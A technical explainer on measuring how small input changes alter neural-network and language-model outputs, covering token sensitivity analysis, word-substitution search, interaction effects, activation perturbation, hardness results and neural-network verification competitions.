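Every search for a flip point moves the input in small steps, but a prompt can only change by whole words, and there is no word a tenth of the way from "slow" to "late". A language model processes a prompt as a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. It usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. An investigator who changes a word has to check that the prompt still means the same thing and separate the effect of the change from the random variation between answers.

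### Why words need different methods

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, define the sensitivity of a token t as a limit, much like a slope:

sensitivity(t) = limit of ω(S(x), S(x′)) / ‖δ‖ as ‖δ‖ approaches 0

S(x) is the set of answers the model might give to the prompt x, with their probabilities. The prompt x′ is the same prompt after the token has moved by δ, and ω is a distance between two such distributions. This limit doesn't exist for words, because the smallest move is to a neighbour, a token with a similar embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "Large" has close neighbours such as "big", but the neighbours of "California" are all other places, so the smallest possible change is bigger for some words than for others.

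A rewording can also change the question. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an AI-assisted audit of 600 multiple-choice exam questions, rewritten in six previously published ways. Only 261 were judged to still pose the same task, and three of the six kinds of rewrite failed in every case. Hu and colleagues call the audit preliminary. The rewrites that failed it did not cause more errors than those that passed. Qwen3-32B, an open language model, lost its correct answer on 8.6% of the rewrites that passed and 7.4% of those that failed.

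A model's answers can also differ by chance. Suppose a language model would approve a loan application 90% of the time, but only 50% of the time after one word is changed. If the investigator draws one answer from each prompt, the two will differ half the time. But two answers to the unchanged prompt would also differ 18% of the time, so a single disagreement is weak evidence that the word mattered. Making the model always choose its most probable token removes the randomness but hides some effects. If a word lowered the chance of approval from 90% to 60%, "approve" would still be the most probable answer, so the word would appear to have no effect.

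### Comparing two sets of answers

Rauba and colleagues' method, distribution-based sensitivity analysis, needs only black-box access to the model and a separate network that computes embeddings:

1. Sample a set of answers to the unchanged prompt.
2. Replace one token with a near neighbour and sample a set of answers to the new prompt. Do the same for several neighbours.
3. Turn every answer into an embedding, so that two wordings of the same medical advice count as nearly the same answer.
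4. Measure how far each new set is from the original set.
5. Pool the two sets, split the pool at random many times, and measure the distance for each split. The p-value is the share of random splits with a distance at least as large as the real one.
6. Average the distances and the p-values over the neighbours, then move on to the next token.

The measure in step 4 is the energy distance:

E = 2·(mean distance between an original and a new answer) − (mean distance between two original answers) − (mean distance between two new answers)

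The subtractions remove the variation that each prompt produces by itself. In the loan example, let the distance between two decisions be 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. An original and a new decision differ half the time, two original decisions 18% of the time, and two new decisions half the time, so E = 2 × 0.5 − 0.18 − 0.5 = 0.32. If changing the word had no effect, E would be 0.

The formula in Rauba and colleagues' main text uses a similarity where it should use a distance. If similarity is 1 minus distance, the formula gives −0.32 for the loan example, so the most influential words would rank last. The code in their appendix uses distances and gives the right sign.

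That code measures cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two embeddings. When every embedding is scaled to length 1, the formula simplifies to the squared distance between the average embedding of the original answers and that of the new answers. It therefore detects a shift in the average but misses a change that only makes the answers more varied around the same average. Straight-line distance would detect both. Rauba and colleagues found that the two distances ranked words similarly, so the difference probably mattered little for their prompts.

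The neighbours they use are also not as close as the definition suggests. They asked GPT-4 for synonyms because these worked better than neighbours from word2vec, an older set of word embeddings. One prompt describes an executive accused of insider trading, and the listed substitutes for "trading" are "dealing", "stock-jobbing" and "market manipulation", which changes the accusation. The substitutes for "his" include "her", which is a useful test for bias but not a synonym. The algorithm also omits the definition's division by ‖δ‖, so words with only distant neighbours will tend to score higher than words with close neighbours. An investigator should read the substitutes before trusting the ranking.

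An alternative that takes less computation is to fit a local linear model, as LIME does. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) does this for altered prompts.

### The cost and the false alarms

For a prompt of 100 tokens, with 5 neighbours per token and 20 answers per neighbour, the method needs 100 × 5 × 20 = 10,000 answers, plus 20 for the unchanged prompt. At one second per answer, this takes nearly three hours if the queries run one after another. The sample code draws 40 answers per prompt, which doubles the total, and Rauba and colleagues allowed answers of up to 256 tokens. Their printed algorithm also draws a new baseline for every neighbour. An investigator can instead reuse one baseline and make it larger, since 200 baseline answers would add only 2% to the 10,000.

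Testing phrases before words would also save queries, as hierarchical perturbation does for images. Rauba and colleagues leave this to future work and warn that phrase-level and word-level effects aren't independent.

Testing many words produces false positives. If none of the 100 tokens matters and the investigator tests each one at the 5% level, about 5 will look significant by chance. One correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0005 here. The sample code uses 500 random splits, so its smallest p-value above zero is 0.002. Reaching the stricter threshold would take at least 2,000 splits, which require more computing time but no further queries.

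The figure of 5 false alarms applies to one valid test per token, but Rauba and colleagues average the p-values of several neighbours. Averaging makes false alarms rarer and missed effects more common. When a word has no effect, its p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average of five independent ones falls below 0.05 only about once in 120,000 tokens. If one neighbour has a real effect, with a p-value of 0.001, and the p-values of the other four average 0.5, the overall average is 0.4 and the test misses the effect. Pooling the answers from all five neighbours into one test would avoid this averaging, but the four neighbours with no effect would still dilute the effect of the fifth.

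This weakens one of Rauba and colleagues' two main examples, a note about a 45-year-old man with signs of heart failure. They found that none of the five highest-ranked words had a significant effect and concluded that the model's recommendations were stable. But the averaged p-values would probably have been much the same even if a single substitute word had changed the advice.

Their other example is a contract for AI software, in which "agreement", "California" and "AI software" ranked as influential, and "product" and "governed" did not. They take this as a sign that the model attends to the right terms. Without an independent record of which words the model used, the example shows only that the ranking is plausible.

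### Do different models rely on the same words?

Rauba and colleagues used seven language models to rank the words of the clinical note and compared the rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 0.14. Correlations for other pairs ranged from −0.07 to 0.44.

Rauba and colleagues cite GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as an example of similar models that agree more closely, but their correlation of 0.14 is weak, and several unrelated pairs scored higher. The highest correlation was between Mistral-7B, a general language model, and MagicPrompt, which writes prompts for an image generator. There is no obvious reason why these two should process a clinical note similarly.

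The low correlations between models mean either that the models rely on different words or that the rankings are mostly noise. Rauba and colleagues show that the correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 settles as the number of samples grows, but a running average of noise would settle too. A better check is to rank the words twice with the same model, using fresh answers each time. If the two rankings agree closely, the differences between models are real. Until someone runs that check, a ranking from one model is poor evidence about another.

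### Typical rewordings and the worst one

Averaging over neighbours measures the effect of a typical substitution. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, define the average sensitivity of a whole prompt as

S(x) = average over rewordings x′ of D(p(x), p(x′))

Here p(x) is the model's distribution of answers and D measures how far apart two distributions are. The worst-case version takes the largest value of D instead of the average. Hiremath and Hiremath use the average because they can estimate it by sampling and it describes ordinary use better.

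They argue that a model whose answers change easily ought to be uncertain, so they compare the sensitivity with the entropy H, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the possible answers:

score(x) = S(x) − λ·H(x)

A positive score means the answers change more than would be expected from the model's uncertainty. In the loan example, a fall from 90% to 50% approval gives D = 0.4 if D is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. The entropy of the original distribution is 0.325. If this is the only rewording, the score is 0.075 with λ = 1 and −0.25 with λ = 2, so the investigator's choice of λ determines whether the model counts as overconfident.

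Hiremath and Hiremath report that the score predicts failures better than entropy alone. They also claim that the score limits how badly the model can do on the worst rewording, but their proof has a gap. They derive an upper limit that contains the worst-case sensitivity, then replace that sensitivity with the average, which is smaller. Suppose a prompt has 100 equally likely rewordings, of which 99 change nothing and one reverses a certain answer. The worst-case sensitivity is 1 and the average is 0.01, so a limit that holds with the worst case in the formula may not hold with the average.

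A random sample of 20 of the 100 rewordings would miss the one bad rewording 80% of the time. With distribution-based sensitivity analysis, an investigator can record the largest distance for each token as well as the average without collecting more answers. The largest of several noisy measurements is usually too high, so the investigator should test the substitute that produced it again with fresh answers.

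### Letting the gradient choose the word

White-box access makes it cheaper to look for the worst substitution. A network replaces each token with an embedding before doing anything else, so the score of a text classifier has a slope with respect to every number in every embedding. No word has an embedding an infinitesimal distance away, but the slope can still estimate the effect of a jump to a real word:

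estimated change in score = (embedding of new word − embedding of old word) · gradient

The dot means multiplying each difference by its slope and adding the products. One backward pass gives the gradient for every word in the text, and the rest is simple arithmetic. A text of 100 words and a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 5 million single-word substitutions. The investigator can rank them all this way, keep those that preserve the meaning and grammar, and run the classifier on the few dozen highest-ranked.

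The estimate can be badly wrong because the jump is long. Suppose the example network from earlier sections scores a single word, whose embedding is (x1, x2). The original word is at (0.52, 0.2), on the ramp, where the score is 0.22 and the gradient is (10, 0.1). Three candidates give these results:

| Embedding of the new word | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| (0.57, 0.3) | 0.51 | 0.51 |
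| (0.9, 0.1) | 3.79 | 0.79 |
| (0.48, 0.9) | −0.33 | −0.13 |

The estimate is exact for the first word because that word is on the same ramp. For the others, it extends the ramp past its ends. It still ranks the words correctly here, but in a flat part of the network the gradient would not reveal the ramp, as happened in the search for flip points. The investigator must therefore run the classifier on each chosen word, and can also test a random sample of low-ranked words to see what the gradient missed.

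To change several words, the investigator usually makes the best single substitution, recomputes the gradient and repeats. This avoids trying every combination, whose number grows very quickly, but it misses pairs of words that have an effect only together.

The method suits classifiers because they have a score to differentiate. A language model's written answer has no single score, and sampling each token at random interrupts the gradient calculation. An investigator can instead choose one answer in advance and take the gradient of its probability. This shows what affects the probability of that answer, but not what else the model might have written.

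### Words that act together

The effect of a word often depends on the words around it. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, use the sentence "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. Neither word means that alone. Let v be the score of the correct answer when only the listed words are visible. The interaction of the two words is

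I = v(green, hand) − v(green) − v(hand) + v(neither)

If the score were 2 with both words, 0.1 with either one and 0 with neither, the interaction would be 1.8. For a larger set of words S, the formula adds and subtracts the scores of all its subsets:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) · v(S′), over all subsets S′ of S

The score v is the log odds of the correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)). The interactions of all sets of words add up exactly to this score. Qin and colleagues offer this as proof that the interactions describe the model's reasoning, but any function of masked words can be written as such a sum, so it can't show that the model combines words in this way. The largest 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduce the model's scores, which is better evidence.

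Qin and colleagues used interactions to study prompt sensitivity, the tendency of models to change their answers after trivial changes to a prompt. They gave 50 open models multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, with each question written in five formats that differed only in capital letters, colons and the marks after the option letters. For each format, they masked the words of the question and its options in every combination and computed the interactions.

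One question asked which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the prompt format changed the model's answer from dogs, which is correct, to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed (0.62 to 0.61), but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. The model seems to have kept the topic and lost the negation, which locates the fault more precisely than the wrong answer alone does.

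When the answer changed, about half of the large interactions reversed their sign, and no more than 7% kept their sign and roughly their size. Most large interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. To compare models, Qin and colleagues divide the change in each large interaction by the average of its two absolute sizes, then average the results. An interaction that reverses its sign scores 2, and one that doubles scores 0.67. The models' averages ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even the most stable model is far from stable by this measure, since an interaction that keeps its sign would have to grow more than fourfold to score 1.27.

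Scores were lower for larger models, for instruction-trained models, and when the prompt included a solved example. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token, generally scored higher than dense models, which use all of them. To separate this from size, Qin and colleagues compared models with similar numbers of active weights. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, with about 3 billion active weights, scored 1.58, while the dense Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 1.48.

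Interactions among many words were the least stable, and none of these factors made them much more stable. Some of that instability may come from how interactions are calculated. An interaction of ten words adds and subtracts 1,024 scores, so small independent errors in the scores produce an error 32 times as large in the result, compared with 2 times for two words. This could also cause part of the hidden instability when answers stayed the same.

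The method needs 2^n masked prompts for n words, or about a million for 20 words. For longer prompts, Qin and colleagues select a few important words and phrases and treat the rest as fixed. They got similar results this way with open-ended questions and with paraphrased instructions, mainly on Llama-2 models. Masking can also mislead, as grey patches do on images, because it replaces words with tokens reserved for padding or unknown text. The method requires the probability of the correct answer, so it can't be used on a service that returns only text.

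### Why only some internal differences change the answer

Qin and colleagues also measured how far a change of format moves the model's internal state, but the results were inconsistent. For Mixtral-8x7B, the angle between the states suggested that the version without instruction training was more stable, while the straight-line distance suggested the opposite.

Hu and colleagues explain why the size of an internal change is a poor guide to its effect on the model's answer. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. If a rewrite changes the last token's activations by δ, the correct answer's lead over the runner-up changes by roughly g·δ, where g is the gradient of that lead with respect to the activations. For example, if g is (1, 0), a large change of (0, 5) leaves the lead roughly the same, but a small change of (−0.5, 0) reduces it by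 about 0.5, which is enough to overturn a lead of 0.4.

The size of the internal difference still has some predictive value. Hu and colleagues took 399 questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly and gave it six rewrites of each. Of these rewrites, 193 led to a wrong answer. They predicted these failures from the original lead, the size of the internal difference at layer 52 of 64, and its growth by layer 54. A randomly chosen failure got a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success 95% of the time, compared with 87% when they used the lead alone. On rewrites of questions from another test, ReClor, the same formula reached 93%, but the lead alone reached 96%. The internal measurements may therefore add little on new material.

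To test direction, they took 72 failed rewrites and moved the last token's activations at layer 54 halfway back to their values for the original question. This restored the correct answer in 51% of cases, while random changes of the same size did so in 3%. The gap is unsurprising, because activations so near the output may already contain the answer, in which case moving them halfway back partly restores it.

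A later experiment changed only the output of the attention component at layer 54, which brings in information from other tokens. An earlier version had shown no clear benefit when averaged over all rewrites, so Hu and colleagues revised the rule to target failures and finalized it before testing 250 new ReClor questions. The natural direction, from the rewrite back to the original, repaired 13 of 27 failures, while random directions repaired none in 108 attempts.

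They also checked whether the direction merely carried the letter of the correct option. They put the options in four different orders, which produced 37 failures, and borrowed directions from other questions with the same correct letter:

| Direction used | Repairs | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| From the rewrite back to its own original | 16 | 37 |
| From another question with the same answer letter | 10 | 148 |
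| Random | 0 | 148 |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from something more specific to the question than its answer letter. The benefit also depends on the order of the options. Of the 32 rewrites that failed, 28 failed in only one order and none failed in all four.

The numbers are small, and the component test covered a single model. Each repair also requires the activations for the original question, so the method can diagnose a failure but can't correct a prompt that has no known good version. Hu and colleagues also did not find one direction that repairs every question.

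### Searching the activations directly

An investigator can also search for influential internal changes without starting from a rewrite. The search adds a list of numbers θ to the activations at an early layer and looks for the θ that changes a later layer the most:

maximise ‖h_late(h_early + θ) − h_late(h_early)‖ subject to ‖θ‖ = R

Here h_early and h_late are the activations at the two layers, and R is the fixed length of θ. The investigator starts from a random θ, follows the gradient of this objective while keeping the length at R, and then generates an answer from the model with θ added. Repeating the search, with each new θ kept at right angles to the earlier ones, gives a set of different changes to compare. The investigator doesn't have to specify in advance what the changed model should do.

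The effect of θ depends on R. If R is very small, the best θ is the leading direction in the singular value decomposition of the Jacobian between the two layers, and the model's answer may not change at all. If R is too large, the text becomes incoherent. At intermediate values, the model may keep writing fluently but treat the task differently, for example by answering a question as if it were a line of fiction. To see whether the search was worthwhile, the investigator should compare the result with the effect of adding random vectors of the same length, and try θ on other prompts to see whether its effect is consistent.

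This search perturbs the model's internal activations rather than its input. There may be no prompt that would produce the altered activations, so a striking result shows what the later layers can do, but not necessarily what any wording would make them do. The investigator can look for evidence that wording could have a similar effect by collecting many real rewordings and checking whether any move the early layer's activations in the direction of θ.

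The directions that Hu and colleagues used come from real rewrites, but a rewrite changes the activations of many tokens, while their edits changed only those of the last token. They found that the effect of such an edit differed substantially from that of the whole rewrite.

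## Why the search is slow

Four problems slow the search for sensitive regions. There are many combinations to try, the inputs that matter can be rare, the gradient can be zero around them, and there may be many regions to find. Solving one often doesn't help with the others.

### Too many combinations

Testing 1,000 features one at a time takes about 1,000 queries, but those features form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. At a tenth of a second per query, testing every pair once takes 14 hours and every triple 192 days. These times are for trying only one new value per feature. With ten values per feature, each pair needs 100 queries.

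Prompts take even longer to search, because each position has so many alternatives. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 100-token prompt has 5 million one-word edits and about 12 trillion two-word edits. At 1,000 prompts a second, testing all the one-word edits would take 83 minutes, and testing all the two-word edits would take about 390 years. These times are for one answer per prompt, which is too few to separate an effect from chance.

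With white-box access, finding pairs of features that matter together takes less computation if the network is smooth. The Hessian, the table of second derivatives, describes how the effect of one input changes with another, and software can compute a whole row of it with a few backward passes. For 1,000 features, computing 1,000 rows replaces testing 499,500 pairs. This doesn't work for a ReLU network, because its slopes are constant inside each linear region, so the Hessian is zero wherever it exists. When features matter only together in such a network, it is because units switch on or off between regions, and the Hessian at a single input doesn't capture that.

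### Rare inputs and flat ground

Suppose a network reacts only when six features each fall within a particular band one tenth as wide as the feature's range. A random input meets all six conditions once in a million times, so random sampling takes a million tries on average to get a hit, and 3 million for a 95% chance of at least one. With twelve such features, the average rises to a trillion tries. If N tries produce no hit, the investigator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability of a hit on each try is below about 3/N.

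The search takes far fewer queries once the investigator has one input that triggers the reaction. Starting from that input, the investigator can vary each of the six features in turn through ten values, holding the other five fixed, and find the approximate location of all six bands in 60 queries. It is therefore worth looking through real inputs for examples before sampling random ones.

Without an example, the cost depends on how the network combines the features. Let t_i be 1 when feature i is inside its band and 0 when it is outside, with steep sides. Compare two networks:

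A = t_1 + t_2 + … + t_6

B = ReLU(t_1 + t_2 + … + t_6 − 5)

The output of A rises by 1 whenever a feature enters its band, so the investigator can find the bands separately, in about ten tries each. The output of B stays at 0 until all six features are in their bands. Outside that region the gradient is zero, so a gradient search has no direction to follow, and testing one feature at a time doesn't reveal any of the bands.

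With white-box access, the investigator can read A − 5, the sum inside B's ReLU, and search that instead. This reduces the number of tries from a million to about 60. In a large network, the useful sum may be spread over many units, and finding it can take a long search.

### Many separate regions

A gradient search climbs to a nearby peak and stops. Suppose a network has 50 sensitive regions, and a search from a random start is equally likely to end in any of them. Finding one takes a single run, but finding all 50 takes about 225 on average, because later runs mostly return to regions already found. If only one start in 10,000 leads to a region, the search will probably miss it. The investigator also doesn't know there are 50 regions, so they can't tell when to stop.

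A deep network needs very few units to create many such regions. Two ReLUs can fold the range from 0 to 1 in half:

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

The fold's output climbs from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. Passing that output through a second copy of the fold gives two peaks, and each further copy doubles the number of peaks. Twenty folds use 40 ReLUs and produce more than a million ramps, each less than a millionth wide. Training is unlikely to produce such a regular function, but the example shows that a small number of units doesn't guarantee a short search.

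### What the theorems prove

The local Lipschitz constant L is the steepest the output gets anywhere in a region. An investigator who could compute L quickly would know whether any steep place was left to find. Several theorems show that, if some widely held assumptions are true, no method can compute L quickly for every network.

In these theorems, "quickly" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would also give quick methods for a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. One of these is deciding whether a logical formula is true for some assignment of true and false to its variables. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing L exactly, with straight-line distances, is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with a single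 hidden layer.

In 2020, Jordan and Dimakis showed that when distances are measured by L1 or L∞, no quick method can guarantee an approximation of L within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network's description. They proved this by relating L to the size of the largest set of nodes in a graph with no two directly connected, which is also hard to approximate. Their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed for the logical puzzle grows exponentially with the number of variables. This is a stronger assumption than the usual one, that NP-hard problems have no quick solution.

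Searching a smaller area does not help in general either. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved that it is hard to decide whether a network's output stays within given limits for every input in a set. Their result applies to networks with two layers and one output, and to any set that contains some small solid region. The difficulty therefore comes from the network and not from the shape or size of the area.

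For three-layer networks, even a very loose approximation of L is hard to compute, as *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) explains. The argument adds one more ReLU to the output of a two-layer network for which it is hard to decide whether the score is ever positive. If the score is never positive, the new network outputs 0 everywhere and L is 0. Otherwise L is positive. Even an estimate within a factor of a million of L must be 0 in the first case and positive in the second, so computing one would decide whether the score is ever positive.

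The same paper shows how the cost grows with the number of inputs. A straightforward exact method lists every linear region and computes the slope in each. With n units in each of h hidden layers and d inputs, this takes about n^(h·d) steps, multiplied by a modest factor for the work in each region:

| Units per hidden layer | Hidden layers | Inputs | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 10,000 |
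| 100 | 1 | 5 | 10 billion |
| 100 | 2 | 5 | 100 billion billion |

Froese and colleagues prove that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the worst-case running time of every exact method has the number of inputs in the exponent. The problem is also hard for a fixed number of inputs if the number of layers can grow. However, L can be computed quickly for L1 distances if the network's construction guarantees a convex, bowl-shaped output.

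### A graph puzzle written as a network

Proofs of this kind take a puzzle already known to be hard and rewrite it as a network. Froese and colleagues start with a graph whose nodes come in k colours. The puzzle is to decide whether the graph contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to one another. They build the network as follows:

1. Create one input for each colour, and give every node a whole number as its code. Setting an input to a code selects that node.
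2. For each node, use three ReLUs to make a spike that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back again, all within 1/8 of the node's code.
3. For each connection, make a similar spike that depends on the sum of two inputs and peaks at the sum of the two nodes' codes. Choose the codes so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum.
4. Add up all the spikes.

Suppose there are three colours. The red nodes have codes 1 and 2, the green nodes 4 and 8, and the blue nodes 13 and 21. The input (1, 8, 13) selects one node of each colour and scores 3 points. It scores another point for each connection among the three nodes, which the network detects from the sums 9, 14 and 21. If all three connections exist, the nodes form a triangle and the total is 6. If the graph has no triangle with one node of each colour, no input scores above 5, even with fractional values. A quick method for finding the highest score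 would therefore solve the puzzle quickly.

To get the result for L, Froese and colleagues add an input that shifts all the others at once, multiplied by the number of points available, which is 6 here. When all six spikes rise together, the slope along the new input is 288. If there is no triangle, at least one spike is always missing and L is at most 280. Computing L exactly would therefore show whether there is a triangle, but an estimate with a 5% error would not. This construction thus rules out only exact methods, and the result on approximation needs the extra ReLU.

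This network is hard to search because most of the input space is flat. A gradient search can also easily stop at a combination that scores 5, with nothing nearby to show whether another combination scores 6.

### Quick upper limits and exact solvers

An upper limit on L is much easier to compute than L itself. For a plain layered network, Scaman and Virmaux's AutoLip method multiplies the largest singular value of each weight table. The product is an upper limit because a ReLU never enlarges a difference. In the example network from earlier sections, the two tables have largest singular values of 14.1 and 1.42, so the limit is about 20, while the true value of L is 10.

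AutoLip's limit is too high because it is calculated as if every layer's output pointed exactly in the direction that the next layer stretches most. In an idealised case, where each layer has one dominant direction and these directions are random, Scaman and Virmaux calculate that each ReLU layer multiplies the overestimate by about π. For five layers of weights, with four ReLU layers between them, the limit would be almost 100 times too high.

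Scaman and Virmaux's improved method, SeqLip, handles each pair of neighbouring layers separately and looks for the pattern of active units that gives the largest stretch. In the example, it tries eight patterns and finds the correct value of 10, but a layer of 20 units has about a million patterns. For larger layers, they use a gradient search, which came within 1% of the best pattern wherever they could check. This search can miss the best pattern and return too low a figure, so its result is not guaranteed to be an upper limit.

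A loose limit makes the network look more sensitive than it is. As the first section showed, the correct L guarantees that no perturbation smaller than 0.05 flips the answer at (0.3, 0). AutoLip's limit guarantees this only for perturbations smaller than 0.025.

For small networks, an investigator can compute L exactly. Jordan and Dimakis do this with a mixed-integer program, a set of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. A variable for each ReLU is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. General-purpose solvers can take exponential time on such problems, but they are usually much faster. A solver stopped early still returns a valid upper limit on L. Jordan and Dimakis don't expect their method to work on very large image classifiers. They use it on small networks to measure how far off the quicker estimates are.

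### Branch and bound

Often an investigator doesn't need L, only to know whether any input in a region breaks a rule. Branch and bound checks this by computing an upper limit on the output and dividing the region wherever that limit is too loose. Suppose we want to know whether the example network ever scores above 1.2 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Its highest score there is 1.1.

The simplest upper limit on the score treats each ReLU separately. The first ReLU outputs at most 5, the second outputs at least 0, and x2 adds at most 0.1, so the score is at most 5.1. This limit is poor because it uses x1 = 1 for the first ReLU but an x1 of 0.6 or less for the second.

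A better limit replaces each ReLU with a straight line and keeps track of x1. The output of the first ReLU is never above 5·x1. The output of the second is never below a·(10·x1 − 6), where a can be any number from 0 to 1. The score is therefore at most

5·x1 − a·(10·x1 − 6) + 0.1

With a = 0.5, x1 cancels out and the limit is 3.1, the lowest that any choice of a gives. This still doesn't answer the question, so the software splits the region according to whether the first ReLU is on:

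- If x1 is at most 0.5, both ReLUs are off and the score is at most 0.1.
- If x1 is at least 0.5, the first ReLU outputs exactly 10·x1 − 5. Setting a = 1 then gives a limit of 1.1.

Both limits are below 1.2, so no input in the square scores above 1.2. If either part's limit had stayed above 1.2, the software would have split that part again or found an input in it that scored above 1.2.

Units that are on throughout the region, or off throughout it, never need splitting. The search time depends on the remaining, undecided units, because n of them can require up to 2^n parts. Small regions usually contain fewer undecided units, so searches over small perturbations tend to be easier. The search time also depends on how the network is written. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network to compute the same function with more undecided units, which makes it harder to verify.

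### Verification results in 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how well current software answers such questions. Each case combines a network, a region of inputs, a rule and a time limit. The software must find an input that breaks the rule, called a counterexample, or prove that none exists. The main track had 3,373 cases, with an average limit of 141 seconds. Its networks varied widely in size:

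| Benchmark | Weights and other parameters | Inputs that can vary | Time limit per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 17 minutes on average |
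| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 20 minutes on average |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with straight-line limits like those above and runs on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 cases, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University developed Vibecheck over two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

Two simpler entries show which part of the problem takes so much computation. SuperSimple uses a gradient search to look for counterexamples, then computes linear bounds without splitting the problem into smaller cases. SobolBox only runs inputs through the network and reads the outputs.

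| Tool | Counterexamples found | Regions reported free of them |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 |
| SobolBox | 355 | 204 |

The simple gradient search found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner, but SuperSimple produced only 27% as many proofs. Finding a sensitive region often takes little computation when one exists, and most of the extra computation goes into proving that none remain. The comparison is rough because SuperSimple has results for 17 benchmarks and α,β-CROWN for 24. SobolBox took part in only 11 and checks only sampled inputs, so its reports that a region is clear are not proofs.

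The hardness theorems don't determine how long the search takes on trained networks. They concern the worst case, so they mean that every method is slow on some networks, which may be ones that encode puzzles. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs and 300 units in six layers, and the formula for listing linear regions gives 50^30 steps for them, or about 10^51. When researchers first verified these networks, the times ranged from seconds to days, and some cases never finished. The 2026 competition allowed less than two minutes.

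Still, the 94% success rate doesn't carry over to other networks. The participants voted on which benchmarks to include in the main track, and they could tune their software to each one. Each case also concerned one region chosen in advance, and checking one region is a much smaller task than finding all the sensitive regions of a network.

Konstantin Kaulen's contribution to the competition gives a better idea of how long the search takes on a full set of images. He ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify, with 10,000 test images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 images, and those alone took 832 hours. The share of timeouts ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the six networks. Training for verification also doesn't guarantee accuracy. The two networks trained to withstand the largest perturbations, of 8 brightness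 levels out of 255, classified only about 57% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly.

Language models are much larger than these networks. Qwen3-32B has more than 200 times as many parameters as VGG-16, and the vision transformers in the competition had only two or three layers. The sentence benchmark covers only a small classifier that takes a language model's embeddings as input. Each proof covers a box of embeddings containing a sentence and some of its rewordings, but not rewordings whose embeddings fall outside the box.

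Verification software can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect or incomplete result for α,β-CROWN and 94 for the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT. To catch such errors, one benchmark turns 100 random logical formulas with known answers into ReLU networks, using a method similar to that of the hardness proofs. Because of rounding, a counterexample very close to the limit may pass on one machine and fail on another. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check.

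### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Sometimes it is enough to know how often a rare output will occur, without finding an input that produces it. An output with a probability of one in a million will occur about 1,000 times in a billion requests. Estimating that probability by plain sampling, with a typical error of 10%, takes about 100 million runs. There are three ways to reduce the number of runs.

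Importance sampling draws inputs more often from places where the rare output seems likely and then corrects for the imbalance. In the six-band example, suppose the investigator has reason to think each band lies in the upper half of its feature's range. Sampling only the upper halves makes hits 64 times as frequent, so each hit counts as 1/64. If one band is in the lower half, the samples contain no hits and the estimate is zero, and the investigator can't tell from the samples that it is wrong.

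Splitting approaches the rare output in stages. The investigator runs 1,000 inputs, keeps the tenth with the highest scores, makes altered copies of those to bring the total back to 1,000, and repeats. Six rounds, or about 6,000 runs, are enough to reach an event with a probability of one in a million. The method needs a score that rises as inputs get closer to producing the event, so it could work for network A but not for the output of network B.

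The third way uses white-box access to estimate the probability from the network's parts. Suppose six internal units detect the six bands, and each is active in a tenth of runs. About 900 runs are enough to measure each unit's frequency with a typical relative error of 10%. Multiplying the six frequencies gives about one in a million, even if none of the 900 runs produced the rare output. The calculation assumes the units switch on independently. If all six respond to the same property, they may switch on together, and the true probability could be as high as one in ten. An investigator can test the assumption on pairs of units, since two independent units would both be active in about 1% of runs. But testing pairs can't rule out every kind of dependence among all six.

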